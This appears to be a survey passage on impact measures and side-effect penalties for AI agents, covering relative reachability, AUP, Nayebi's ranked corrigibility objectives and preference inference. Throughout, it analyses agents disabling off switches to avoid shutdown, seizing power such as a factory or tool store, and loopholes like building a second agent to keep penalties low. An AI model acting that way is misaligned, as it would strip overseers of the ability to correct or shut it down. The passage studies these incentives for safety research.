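Relative reachability in its standard form penalises only lost options, so an agent usually incurs no penalty for acquiring more money, computers or a master key. The future-tasks method limits the credit for each task to what the reference agent could get, so an agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for gaining extra power. Neither method would penalise the agent that Turner and colleagues imagine hiding in a factory to avoid being switched off.

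The unreachability penalty discouraged the agent from disabling the off switch in Survival, but only because the agent couldn't undo it. If the agent could re-enable the switch later, the undiscounted version would not penalise the change. A distance-impact penalty covers the agent's power only if that power shows up in the final state, so power that the agent gains and gives up before the end is not penalised.

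Power can help an agent avoid these penalties. Naiff and Goel argue that a sufficiently powerful agent can take actions with a large impact and still keep its ability to achieve its goals, because so many actions are open to it. A robot that can't replace a vase is penalised for breaking one. If the robot controlled a vase factory, it could replace the broken vase with an identical one, so the undiscounted penalty would be close to zero. The robot would then have a reason to take over the factory first. Without a reference agent, the incentive to gain control is more direct. Krakovna warns on AXRP that an agent might try to control its environment to stop people from using up its options.

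These measures also count only what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about the future-tasks method, which protects the agent's own options but not those of the people around it. If a robot locks its owner out of a room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state of the room it could reach before.

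## Attainable utility preservation

A robot that takes a master key can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability does not penalise it for taking the key. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It measures ability by how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary rewards, instead of by which states it could reach.

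### The penalty and a worked example

The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, and the agent learns a Q function for each. Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility for the i-th auxiliary reward if the agent takes action a first. The agent maximises

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)| / Σ Q_i(s,no-op)

Both sums run over the auxiliary rewards. The numerator adds up how much the action raises or lowers each attainable utility, compared with doing nothing for one step. The denominator is the total utility the agent could attain after doing nothing, so the fraction gives the change as a share of that total.

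Suppose the box-carrying robot has auxiliary rewards for sweeping the floor, arranging flowers and stacking chairs. After a no-op it could earn 10, 8 and 6 from them, for a total of 24. It can deliver the box by a shortcut through the vase, deliver it by a detour, or first seize a tool store, which would help with the delivery and everything else. For simplicity, each option counts as one action and λ is 1.

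| Action | Task reward | Attainable utilities | Penalty | Penalised reward | Penalised reward if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1.0 | 10, 2, 6 | 6/24 = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 9.5, 8, 6 | 0.5/24 = 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Tool store | 1.2 | 16, 14, 12 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

The robot chooses the detour. If the penalty counted only losses, the robot would seize the tool store whatever the value of λ, because an action that makes it better able to achieve every goal would have a penalty of zero.

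Dividing by the total makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designer multiplied all three by 1,000, the changes and the total would grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to the rewards can still change the penalty. A fixed bonus that raised every number in the third column by 8 would double the total but leave the changes as they are, so every penalty would halve. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild reference action instead, which removes the effect of added constants as well as units.

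Turner and colleagues explain why an agent should preserve its ability to do jobs that nobody wants done by treating reward design as a repeated game. Designers write a reward, see what goes wrong and correct it. An early mistake does little harm if the agent can still do well under the correct reward, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the factory's machines.

Nobody can write down the correct reward in advance, so the agent can't directly preserve its ability to pursue that reward. But actions that interfere with one goal usually interfere with many others. Spilled paint gets in the way of every job that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to do a range of arbitrary jobs will therefore often stay able to do the right one, even if that job isn't in the range. The method depends on this correlation between attainable utilities, and whether the correlation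 holds is an empirical question.

The argument so far supports only a penalty on losses. The penalty covers gains as well because the designer must also be able to make the correction, and an agent could prevent that by avoiding shutdown. Counting losses also discourages the agent from switching itself off, which would take all three values in the table to zero, for a penalty of exactly λ.

### Value-difference measures

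Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of one formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. Each x is a source of value, V_x(s) is how much of that value is available from s, and w_x is a weight. The function f turns the difference V_x(s′) − V_x(s), which is positive when value is lost, into a penalty.

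| Part | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | Every state | Every auxiliary reward |
| V_x(s) | Reachability of x from s | Most reward obtainable from s under x |
| w_x | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of auxiliary rewards |
| f | max(difference, 0) | Absolute value of the difference |

A designer can choose f independently of the rest of the penalty, so a reachability measure could count gains and an attainable utility measure could ignore them. The tool store example changes only f. Whether a penalty restrains power-seeking therefore depends little on whether it measures states or rewards.

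Reachability is a kind of attainable utility. If a reward function gives 1 the first time the agent reaches state x and 0 otherwise, the most the agent can earn is its discounted chance of reaching x. AUP with one such reward for every state and no penalty on gains is roughly relative reachability. Other auxiliary rewards can express more than reachability. For instance, a reward for tidiness can give partial credit to thousands of different arrangements of a room.

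The general formula can also take account of what people care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, so that states with an intact vase would count for more than states with a chair in some exact position. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing the rewards more carefully. A company could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q functions it learned. Those functions could then be used to penalise the robot, in a more ambitious job, for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or equipment. This proposal was speculative, and their experiments tested a much cruder approach.

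### Random rewards in five gridworlds

For each trial, Turner and colleagues made 30 auxiliary rewards by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, so the rewards contain no information about what people want. The agent spent 4,000 episodes moving at random to learn the Q functions and another 2,000 mostly following its current best policy. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect the gridworld tested for.

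Three of the five gridworlds resemble ones from earlier sections. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, and in Offset, it can put a rescued vase back on the belt. Correction is the off-switch gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues called Survival. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent should not bump into them. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

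The main AUP agent had a perfect model of each gridworld, planned nine steps ahead and used inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Gridworlds it fails |
|---|---|
| AUP with planning | None |
| AUP without a model, comparing one step only | Correction |
| AUP counting only losses | Correction |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
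| AUP with inaction from the start as baseline | Offset |
| Relative reachability with inaction from the start as baseline | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Relative reachability fails exactly where we would expect from the other rows, because it penalizes only losses and uses inaction from the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary rewards themselves.

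Using auxiliary rewards takes less computation. In the room with 20 vases, relative reachability needed nearly 18 trillion pairs of states, while AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards and five actions would need about 630 million Q-values. The agent can learn these with ordinary Q-learning while it learns the task, and Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values in a finite environment.

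They also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough in Options. If attainable utilities were unrelated, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that discouraged side effects. The result therefore supports the claim that they are correlated, though only weakly for larger worlds. In a gridworld with a few dozen states, a stuck crate makes a large fraction of them unreachable, which changes the attainable utility of almost any random reward. In a real building, a broken vase affects only a tiny share of the things a robot could do.

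Performance also depended on the discount factor γ and was best in Options at about 0.996. With a low γ, an attainable utility depends mostly on the squares next to the agent, so every step changes it and the penalty discourages ordinary movement. As γ approaches 1, the Q functions take more experience to learn.

### The off switch

In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. Two steps aren't enough to reach the goal, so the best outcome is an unfinished task. An agent that never did anything would also pass, but the planning agent completed its task in the other four gridworlds with the same settings, so it didn't pass merely by being passive.

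The agent without a model failed because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the agent is running. If the agent waits now, it can still disable the switch on its next move. Disabling it immediately therefore changes the agent's attainable utility very little, by 1 in Turner and colleagues' calculation. Compared with being off, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor. The rollouts capture this larger difference because, nine steps later, the agent is running in one simulated future and off in the other.

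The agent without a model left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, simply because the penalty for reaching the goal then outweighed the reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so every attainable utility drops to zero and the penalty is λ. The net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and when this is negative, the agent has no reason to go to the goal or to disable anything in its way.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two groups' results. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with any penalty based on the starting state left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' corresponding AUP agent disabled it. Turner and colleagues fixed the penalty weight λ at 0.67 for that comparison, and report that their agent also spared the switch when λ exceeded 1. Krakovna and colleagues chose whichever weight gave the best hidden score, and may have chosen one so high that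 the goal was no longer worth pursuing.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds were small enough for their values to be stored in a table. In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley thought that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments such as their SafeLife grids, which follow the rules of the Game of Life. In 2020, Turner et al. tried applying AUP to SafeLife levels with billions of possible states.

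The agent in SafeLife sees a window of 25 by 25 squares around itself. It can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. Cells beside the agent neither appear nor die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green cells don't affect the reward. The hidden side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to this score.

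With billions of states, an agent could never learn the value of a random number attached to each. Turner et al. therefore generated a single auxiliary reward that a network could learn:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A network learns to compress each view into one number, from which it can roughly reconstruct the view. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
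3. The agent spends 1 million steps learning a Q function for that reward.
4. It spends 3.9 million steps learning the task, with a penalty of λ·|Q(s,a) − Q(s,no-op)|. During this stage λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The formula leaves out the division by the total. The procedure does not mark green cells as important, and nobody selected the auxiliary reward for being useful.

Turner et al. compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. They also trained an agent with a naive penalty on the number of cells that differed from their starting state.

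| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty | Naive penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | Higher | Less reward, similarly few side effects |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build, with random new cells | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove, easy | About 75% | About the same | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

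In the three tasks with no random change, counting changed cells is nearly the same as computing the hidden score, so the naive penalty had an unusual advantage. In the task where new cells appear at random, the naive agent wandered and achieved nothing. AUP was the only method that reduced side effects in all four tasks and still earned a competitive reward in most of them. AUP took about 8 hours of GPU time per run, compared with 6 without the penalty.

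In two tasks, the penalised agents did better at the task than the unpenalised ones. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. This is true of an optimal policy whenever the penalty changes what the agent does, but trained policies aren't optimal.

In the gridworlds, more auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, a result that surprised Turner et al. and that they could not fully explain. They suspect that attainable utilities are so strongly correlated that one auxiliary reward is enough. They also found that auxiliary rewards built from longer encodings were harder to learn. Another possibility they raise is that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to guide learning, since the penalised agents learned faster than the others.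 If so, some of the benefit did not come from preserving the ability to pursue other goals.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the agent with default settings earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward but caused just over half as many side effects, instead of 28%. Results depended on which levels the generator produced. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Agents with the worst AUP setting still always caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. When the final value of λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

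A simpler auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken view, removed 48% of side effects in the task with random new cells but did little in the other three. So the choice of auxiliary reward matters even when nobody is trying to encode human preferences in it. The four tasks tested only for side effects, because none of them gave the agent an off switch to disable or much power to gain.

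Learning good Q functions remains the practical obstacle to using AUP. Overman and Bayati list it as one of AUP's main limitations. Their version for language-model agents replaces the Q functions with any scores that overseers, such as smaller models, can assign to an action.

### Penalising an agent for getting better at its own task

In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a variant for superhuman agents that has no separate auxiliary rewards. Turner had considered using survival as the auxiliary reward, giving the agent 1 for every step it is running. Most ways of gaining power also help an agent survive, so penalizing changes in attainable survival would also penalize them. But a clever agent could build a device that monitors its behaviour and restricts it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. Its attainable survival would then stay constant while its ability to do its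 real task increased greatly.

This loophole exists because the auxiliary reward differs from the one the agent is pursuing. Turner's remedy was to make them the same. The catastrophic convergence conjecture had led Turner to focus on removing an agent's reasons to gain power. Since an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, Turner argued, the designer can penalise it for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. The penalty is

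λ · max(E[V(state after a)] − E[V(state after no-op)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s,no-op))

where V and Q now refer to the task reward. The upper part leaves out whatever reward the agent collects on the current step, since otherwise it would be penalised for doing its job. It counts only increases, because cautious behaviour often lowers the most an agent could earn. The lower part is the cost of waiting one step. Turner chose it because a superhuman agent can already do nearly anything, so even a drastic action might change V by only a small amount, and the penalty should not shrink with it.

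This penalty can stop the box-carrying robot from delivering its box. At the start, the straight path takes four steps and V is 0.73. A step forward raises V to 0.81, while waiting leaves it at 0.73, so the numerator is 0.081. The denominator is 0.73 − 0.66, or 0.073, which makes the penalty 1.11λ. The next two steps have the same penalty, and the last, which delivers the box, has none. After discounting, the straight path is worth 0.73 − 3.01λ, so the robot takes it when λ is below about 0.24 and otherwise stands still.

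Going around the vase is worth 0.59 − 3.44λ, less than the straight path at every λ. No choice of λ makes the robot avoid the vase, because the formula includes only the delivery. The penalty also counts getting closer to the goal as a gain in power, since a robot three steps from finishing can earn more than one four steps away.

Krakovna made both objections in general terms. She argued that the task reward and the penalty directly oppose each other, so the agent may either optimise the task as before or do nothing, depending on λ. She also argued that the variant can't avoid side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that it would do badly in SafeLife, but he was trying to prevent power-seeking in superhuman agents. Such an agent might avoid breaking vases anyway, as long as people had power over it.

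Krakovna replied that some catastrophes don't involve gaining power. In her example, an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses accidentally lets one escape. The variant penalises an AI for getting better at its task, so it would penalise this one for reading biology textbooks but not for causing a pandemic.

Rohin Shah doubted that the underlying idea made sense, because optimising for something usually involves putting oneself in a better position to get it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month without expanding capacity or upgrading machines. Shah thought this sounded clear only because the instruction names the forbidden upgrades. The instruction leaves open whether the manager may repair a machine, lengthen the shifts or switch to better steel.

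Turner tried the variant in Correction, where the agent disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less. That result doesn't show whether the agent accepts shutdown or has stopped trying, because the best outcome in Correction is an unfinished task. Krakovna proposed a better test, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some weight, a good penalty should make the agent just put the strawberry on the plate. Turner later conceded that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. They also leave the agent free to build a second agent that keeps the measured penalty low.

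### Impact as one of five ranked objectives

Under AUP, a large enough task reward can outweigh any penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the penalty a fixed rank above the task instead. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
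2. Keep the off switch as likely to work as it was before.
3. Say nothing false.
4. Keep impact low, as measured by a version of AUP.
5. Do the task, whose utility always lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with the weights spaced so that a lower objective cannot outweigh those above it. Let B be 1, and suppose that the agent's smallest nonzero impact scores 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The most the agent could gain on the task is 2, by going from −1 to 1, while the smallest impact lowers the sum by 0.1 × 21, or 2.1. This works only if the task utility is bounded, as was also true for Armstrong and Levinstein.

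Nayebi adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe the full state. Such an agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it predicts the belief b′ that it will hold after its action. With k auxiliary utilities u_i, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/k) · Σ |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

Suppose one auxiliary utility is 1 when the vase is whole, and another is 1 when the off switch works. If an action lowers the robot's confidence that the vase is whole from 90% to 20% and doesn't affect the switch, the penalty is (0.7 + 0)/2, or 0.35.

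This formula differs from the original in two important ways. It compares how good the states are under each u_i, not how much the agent could achieve from them, so it registers a gain in power only if the designer writes that power into an auxiliary utility. Its no-op is an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is the present state. If the vase were about to fall by itself, the fall would count towards the agent's impact. In a longer run, this could bring back the incentive to interfere.

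The first theorem concerns a single round in which the agent can act, ask for approval or switch itself off, and the person and the agent may have different information. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy asks for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has zero measured impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The proof shows that replacing the offending choice in any policy that breaks one of these rules increases the weighted sum. The first objective accounts for most of this result, because once the agent always waits for approval, the impact penalty only affects the choice between truthful messages. The proof requires a truthful message with zero impact to be available.

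A second theorem allows for errors in the learned objectives and in planning. The probability of breaking a rule is at most C·ε, where ε combines these errors and C depends on the gaps between the weights, with wider gaps giving a lower C. With the weights above, C is about 11, mainly because the impact objective's weight exceeds the task's by only 0.1. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the failure probability is therefore about 11%.

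The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's multiplied by B), so that later rewards can't make up for breaking a rule now. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't achieve this when γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping rewards to limit the later ones. The condition is stricter for the impact objective, whose margin can't exceed its own weight. The sum is more than four times that weight, so without clipping γ must be below 1/9, and an agent that discounts so steeply hardly plans ahead. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, it includes a factor of 111 after three rounds and more than a billion after ten.

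Nayebi also derives a condition under which people benefit overall, provided they switch the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown. In the single-round case, the condition allows small errors. Over many rounds, it requires the task utility in the worst safe case to be at least B. Since B is also the maximum, every safe round would have to reach it, and the theorem then permits no error.

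## Which effects count as harmful

Most of the penalties so far measure how large a change is, or how many options it opens or closes, but not whether anyone would mind it. In some tasks, a penalty that doesn't account for people's values does more harm than having no penalty.

### Poison and oxygen

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the rate of production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product but leave different waste, some of it toxic and some, such as oxygen, harmless.

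Suppose one reaction releases 1 kg of poison per hour, another releases 100 kg of oxygen per hour, and both earn a task reward of 10 per hour. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the rewards become 10 − λ and 10 − 100λ, while closing the plant is worth 0. The system chooses the poison if λ is between 0 and 10 and closes the plant if λ is above 10, so no positive λ makes oxygen the best choice. With no penalty, the system would be indifferent between the two reactions and might choose oxygen, but a λ between 0 and 10 ensures that it chooses the poison.

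Rescaling the measurements doesn't solve this. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen variables and leave the others alone, and divides the weight on each variable by the largest change it can undergo. This stops a distance in millimetres from outweighing a broken vase. But if the plant could release at most 2 kg of poison or 200 kg of oxygen per hour, both reactions would now have a penalty of λ/2. The scaled penalty reflects how large a change is relative to the largest possible change in that variable, which has little to do with how much it matters. Armstrong's planetary example shows the same problem, with a tiny shift in the orbits counting for more than the death of every human.

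A penalty on all change also discourages welcome side effects. If the plant's controller found a free way to absorb carbon dioxide while it worked, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the penalty would count the cleaner air as a deviation. They concede that very good side effects may be unlikely. A penalty on losses alone might not discourage absorbing the gas, but it wouldn't encourage it either.

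A designer who uses attainable utility could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, so that poisoned air lowers them. Lindner and colleagues reply that these rewards would have to be roughly right in every state the agent might reach, and the designer could get them wrong just as easily as the original reward. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to obtain people's preferences without writing them all down.

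### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the way people have arranged their surroundings as evidence of what they want. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy corridor, people have probably taken care to walk around it.

Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has an even chance of breaking it on each trip through the corridor, while a careful person never breaks it. After ten trips by the careless person, the chance that the vase is still intact is 1/1,024. An intact vase is therefore evidence that the person is careful, because it is about a thousand times as likely with a careful person as with a careless one.

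The method generalises this reasoning:

1. The designer describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives the robot an accurate model of how actions change the world.
2. The robot assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for T steps before it arrived. She usually chose actions that served her own reward function, but sometimes made mistakes.
3. The robot looks for the weights on the features that make the present state most likely, taking account of every past that could have led to it.
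4. It adds the inferred reward to the task reward, with a number that sets the balance between them.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds against three alternatives: the task reward alone, a penalty on any change in the features, and relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start.

| Gridworld | Task reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
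|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the way to a door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A moving toy train breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Alice has been picking apples, and the task reward is zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The train needs a new battery, which the task reward omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The vase stands where Alice never walked | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

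In the second gridworld, the robot penalized for changing features immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the fourth, both penalties counted putting a battery into the train as a side effect. The robot that inferred preferences used the fact that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running to infer that Alice wanted it to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that would explain the missing one equally well.

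In the last row, Alice never went near the vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about her preferences from seeing it intact, and walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it considered every possible starting point, including some from which a careless Alice would have broken the vase.

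The robot's inferences also depend on T, the length of time it assumes Alice has been acting. If it overestimates T, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, but two apples in a basket become weaker evidence that she wants apples, because she could have picked many more in that time.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses preferences about conditions that people didn't bring about themselves. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of what people have done, so a robot couldn't infer this preference from their behaviour. They think this matters little for a household robot and more for a powerful system. The inferred reward can also lead the robot to do tasks nobody assigned, such as picking apples when its owner wanted something else. The method also depends on a hand-written list of features, so somebody must think to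 include vases, though they don't have to specify whether breaking them is bad.

### Asking which features may change

A robot that can talk to its owner can ask which effects are harmful instead of guessing. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of the environment into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure about. The robot treats the uncertain features as forbidden until its owner says otherwise. This keeps it safe, but may leave it with only a slow route or none, so the problem is to ask useful questions without asking too many.

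In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require the robot to open a door and perhaps move a box. An algorithm finds the best route for different combinations of permissions about what the robot may disturb. If none of these routes disturbs a particular box, the robot doesn't need to ask about it.

The robot then chooses the questions with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much worse it might do than if it had asked something else. Suppose the known safe route takes 20 steps, the carpet route 8 and the door route 12, and the robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden but the door was allowed, so it takes 20 steps instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden but the carpet was allowed, so it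 takes 20 steps instead of 8, a regret of 12. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that their algorithm finds the best set of questions by this standard. In 1,500 randomly generated grids with ten carpets each, it found that set much faster than an exhaustive search did. Its advantage over a simpler rule that picks questions greedily was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten mattered.

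Their robot starts with a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the robot starts without a known safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

Permissions express preferences crudely. An owner might let the robot open a door as long as it closes it afterwards, and each such condition multiplies the questions the robot might need to ask. Permissions also cannot express trade-offs. Like any other hard constraint, a ban on breaking eggs prevents the robot from making an omelette, even if the owner considers the omelette worth the eggs.

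Lindner and colleagues suggest combining questions with an ordinary impact measure, so that the system treats a large penalty as a reason to consult the designer instead of subtracting it. The chemical plant's controller would then ask about both kinds of waste, and anyone who knew some chemistry could tell it to choose the oxygen. This uses the measure to detect that a lot is about to change, which requires no knowledge of values. The approach would help much less if every ordinary action produced a large penalty, as might happen in a chaotic environment.

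### Learning a separate penalty

An agent may not know that a side effect exists until someone points it out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its designers never modelled the effect on rugs. The robot collects feedback on its behaviour, learns to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't yet met, and replans. The feedback can come from a person who approves actions, corrects them or demonstrates a better way, or from the robot's own exploration.

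They keep this learned penalty separate from the task reward and give the task priority, whereas Nayebi ranks low impact above the task. The designer sets a slack, the amount of task reward that the robot may give up to reduce side effects. For the box-carrying robot, going around the vase reduces the task reward by 0.14, so a slack of 0.14 is enough to save the vase. If the vase blocks the corridor, the robot can spare it only by abandoning a delivery worth 0.73, so it breaks the vase unless the slack is at least 0.73.

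A slack is easier to understand than a penalty weight, because the designer can state it in units of the task, such as minutes of delay, without deciding how many minutes a clean rug is worth. But the robot will not sacrifice more than the slack allows, however bad the side effect is. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The restriction also matters for learning, because the robot may have to dirty a few rugs before it learns to avoid them.

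The feedback can mislead the robot if it covers an unrepresentative sample of situations, and the robot can't learn about rugs at all if its description of the world leaves them out. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that used both explicit and implicit feedback and reduced avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated environments.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose changing the room instead of the robot. The robot shows a person some of the paths it plans to take, and the person makes small alterations, such as rolling up the rug, that prevent the damage without getting in the robot's way. This can remove even side effects that no policy could avoid in the original room. The person must be able to predict from a few examples what the robot will do, and must be free to rearrange the room.

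### Counting what other people can do

Many side effects are bad because they stop somebody else from doing something, which a measure of the robot's own abilities can miss. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead add a reward for how well others could do after the agent has finished. On its last step, the agent receives

task reward + γ · α · Σ P(V) · V(final state)

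Each V is a value function that someone who comes later might have, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficient α sets how much other people's prospects count.

In one experiment, two agents each need the only key to a factory. They work at the same time, and the caring agent receives α times the other's reward as well as its own:

| Caring coefficient α | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
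|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first and waits | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90. Going second lowers the caring agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only once α exceeds 1. Very little concern for the other agent therefore prevents nearly all the harm in this example.

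The designer still has to decide how to combine the interests of several people. Alamdari and colleagues show this with a doll that the agent plays with and then leaves for others. If the agent maximises the average benefit, it puts the doll near most of the others. If it maximises the benefit to whoever is worst off, it puts the doll closer to the one furthest away. If it is penalised for making anybody worse off but gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it. In another example, an agent that cares a great deal about one neighbour's garden builds a fence around it, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

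They don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. In some environments the agent also has a reason never to finish its task, because it is penalized for harming others only when it finishes.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The paper compares plans that change as few facts as possible with plans that keep as many of the other agents' goals as possible within reach. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf changes only one fact, but a shorter agent can no longer use the tool.

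In one test problem, a truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. The plan with the fewest changes cut this to 13 but still blocked all three goals. The plan that protected goals blocked only one, because the truck used its limited ability to clean up oil where the animals needed to pass. In another problem, the plan with the fewest changes cut the number from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising change can therefore make things worse for others, even in ordinary situations.

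The planner took 38 seconds on the truck problem when protecting goals, compared with half a second for ordinary planning. It also protects only the goals on a list it is given. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting those goals could disrupt others not on the list.

Some harms leave every goal physically achievable. If a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, its owner can still reach every cup but no longer knows where the cups are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for changes in what people know or believe. They extended an existing method to avoid some of these effects, but regard the general problem as unsolved.

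### Does a measure that needs human values save any work?

All these methods need information about what people want. The chemical plant's designer has to find out that poison is worse than oxygen, and the doll's designer has to decide whose interests count. A sceptic could object that impact measures were supposed to make this work unnecessary, and that a designer who can specify human values doesn't need an impact measure.

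Naiff and Goel accept that a complete account of human values would also solve the problem of side effects, but they argue that impact is easier to learn than value. People who disagree about what is good may still agree about which changes are big. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact, though not on whether it is a good idea. We can also measure impact through things we don't value in themselves. Hardly anyone values the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would be good evidence that something we do value is about to change.

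Their other argument is that mistakes about impact matter less if they are on the side of caution. An agent that overestimates an action's impact merely does less than it could. Where people disagree about the impact, the designer can use the highest estimate anyone gives. The measure also needs to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, since the agent should avoid high-impact ones whether their impact is large or enormous.

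The argument from agreement works best for extreme cases such as invasions, where a designer least needs help. People agree much less about ordinary changes. Naiff and Goel themselves mention that someone who loses their faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as very important. A visitor may see a shelf of worn-out toys as rubbish, but its owner would be heartbroken if a robot cleared it.

Using the highest estimate resolves such disagreements by letting any one person veto an action. If each of 100 people independently considers a random 1% of actions to be high-impact, at least one of them will object to about 63% of all actions. With 1,000 people, at least one will object to nearly every action. Real objections overlap more than this, but an agent that serves a whole city would still have few actions it could take.

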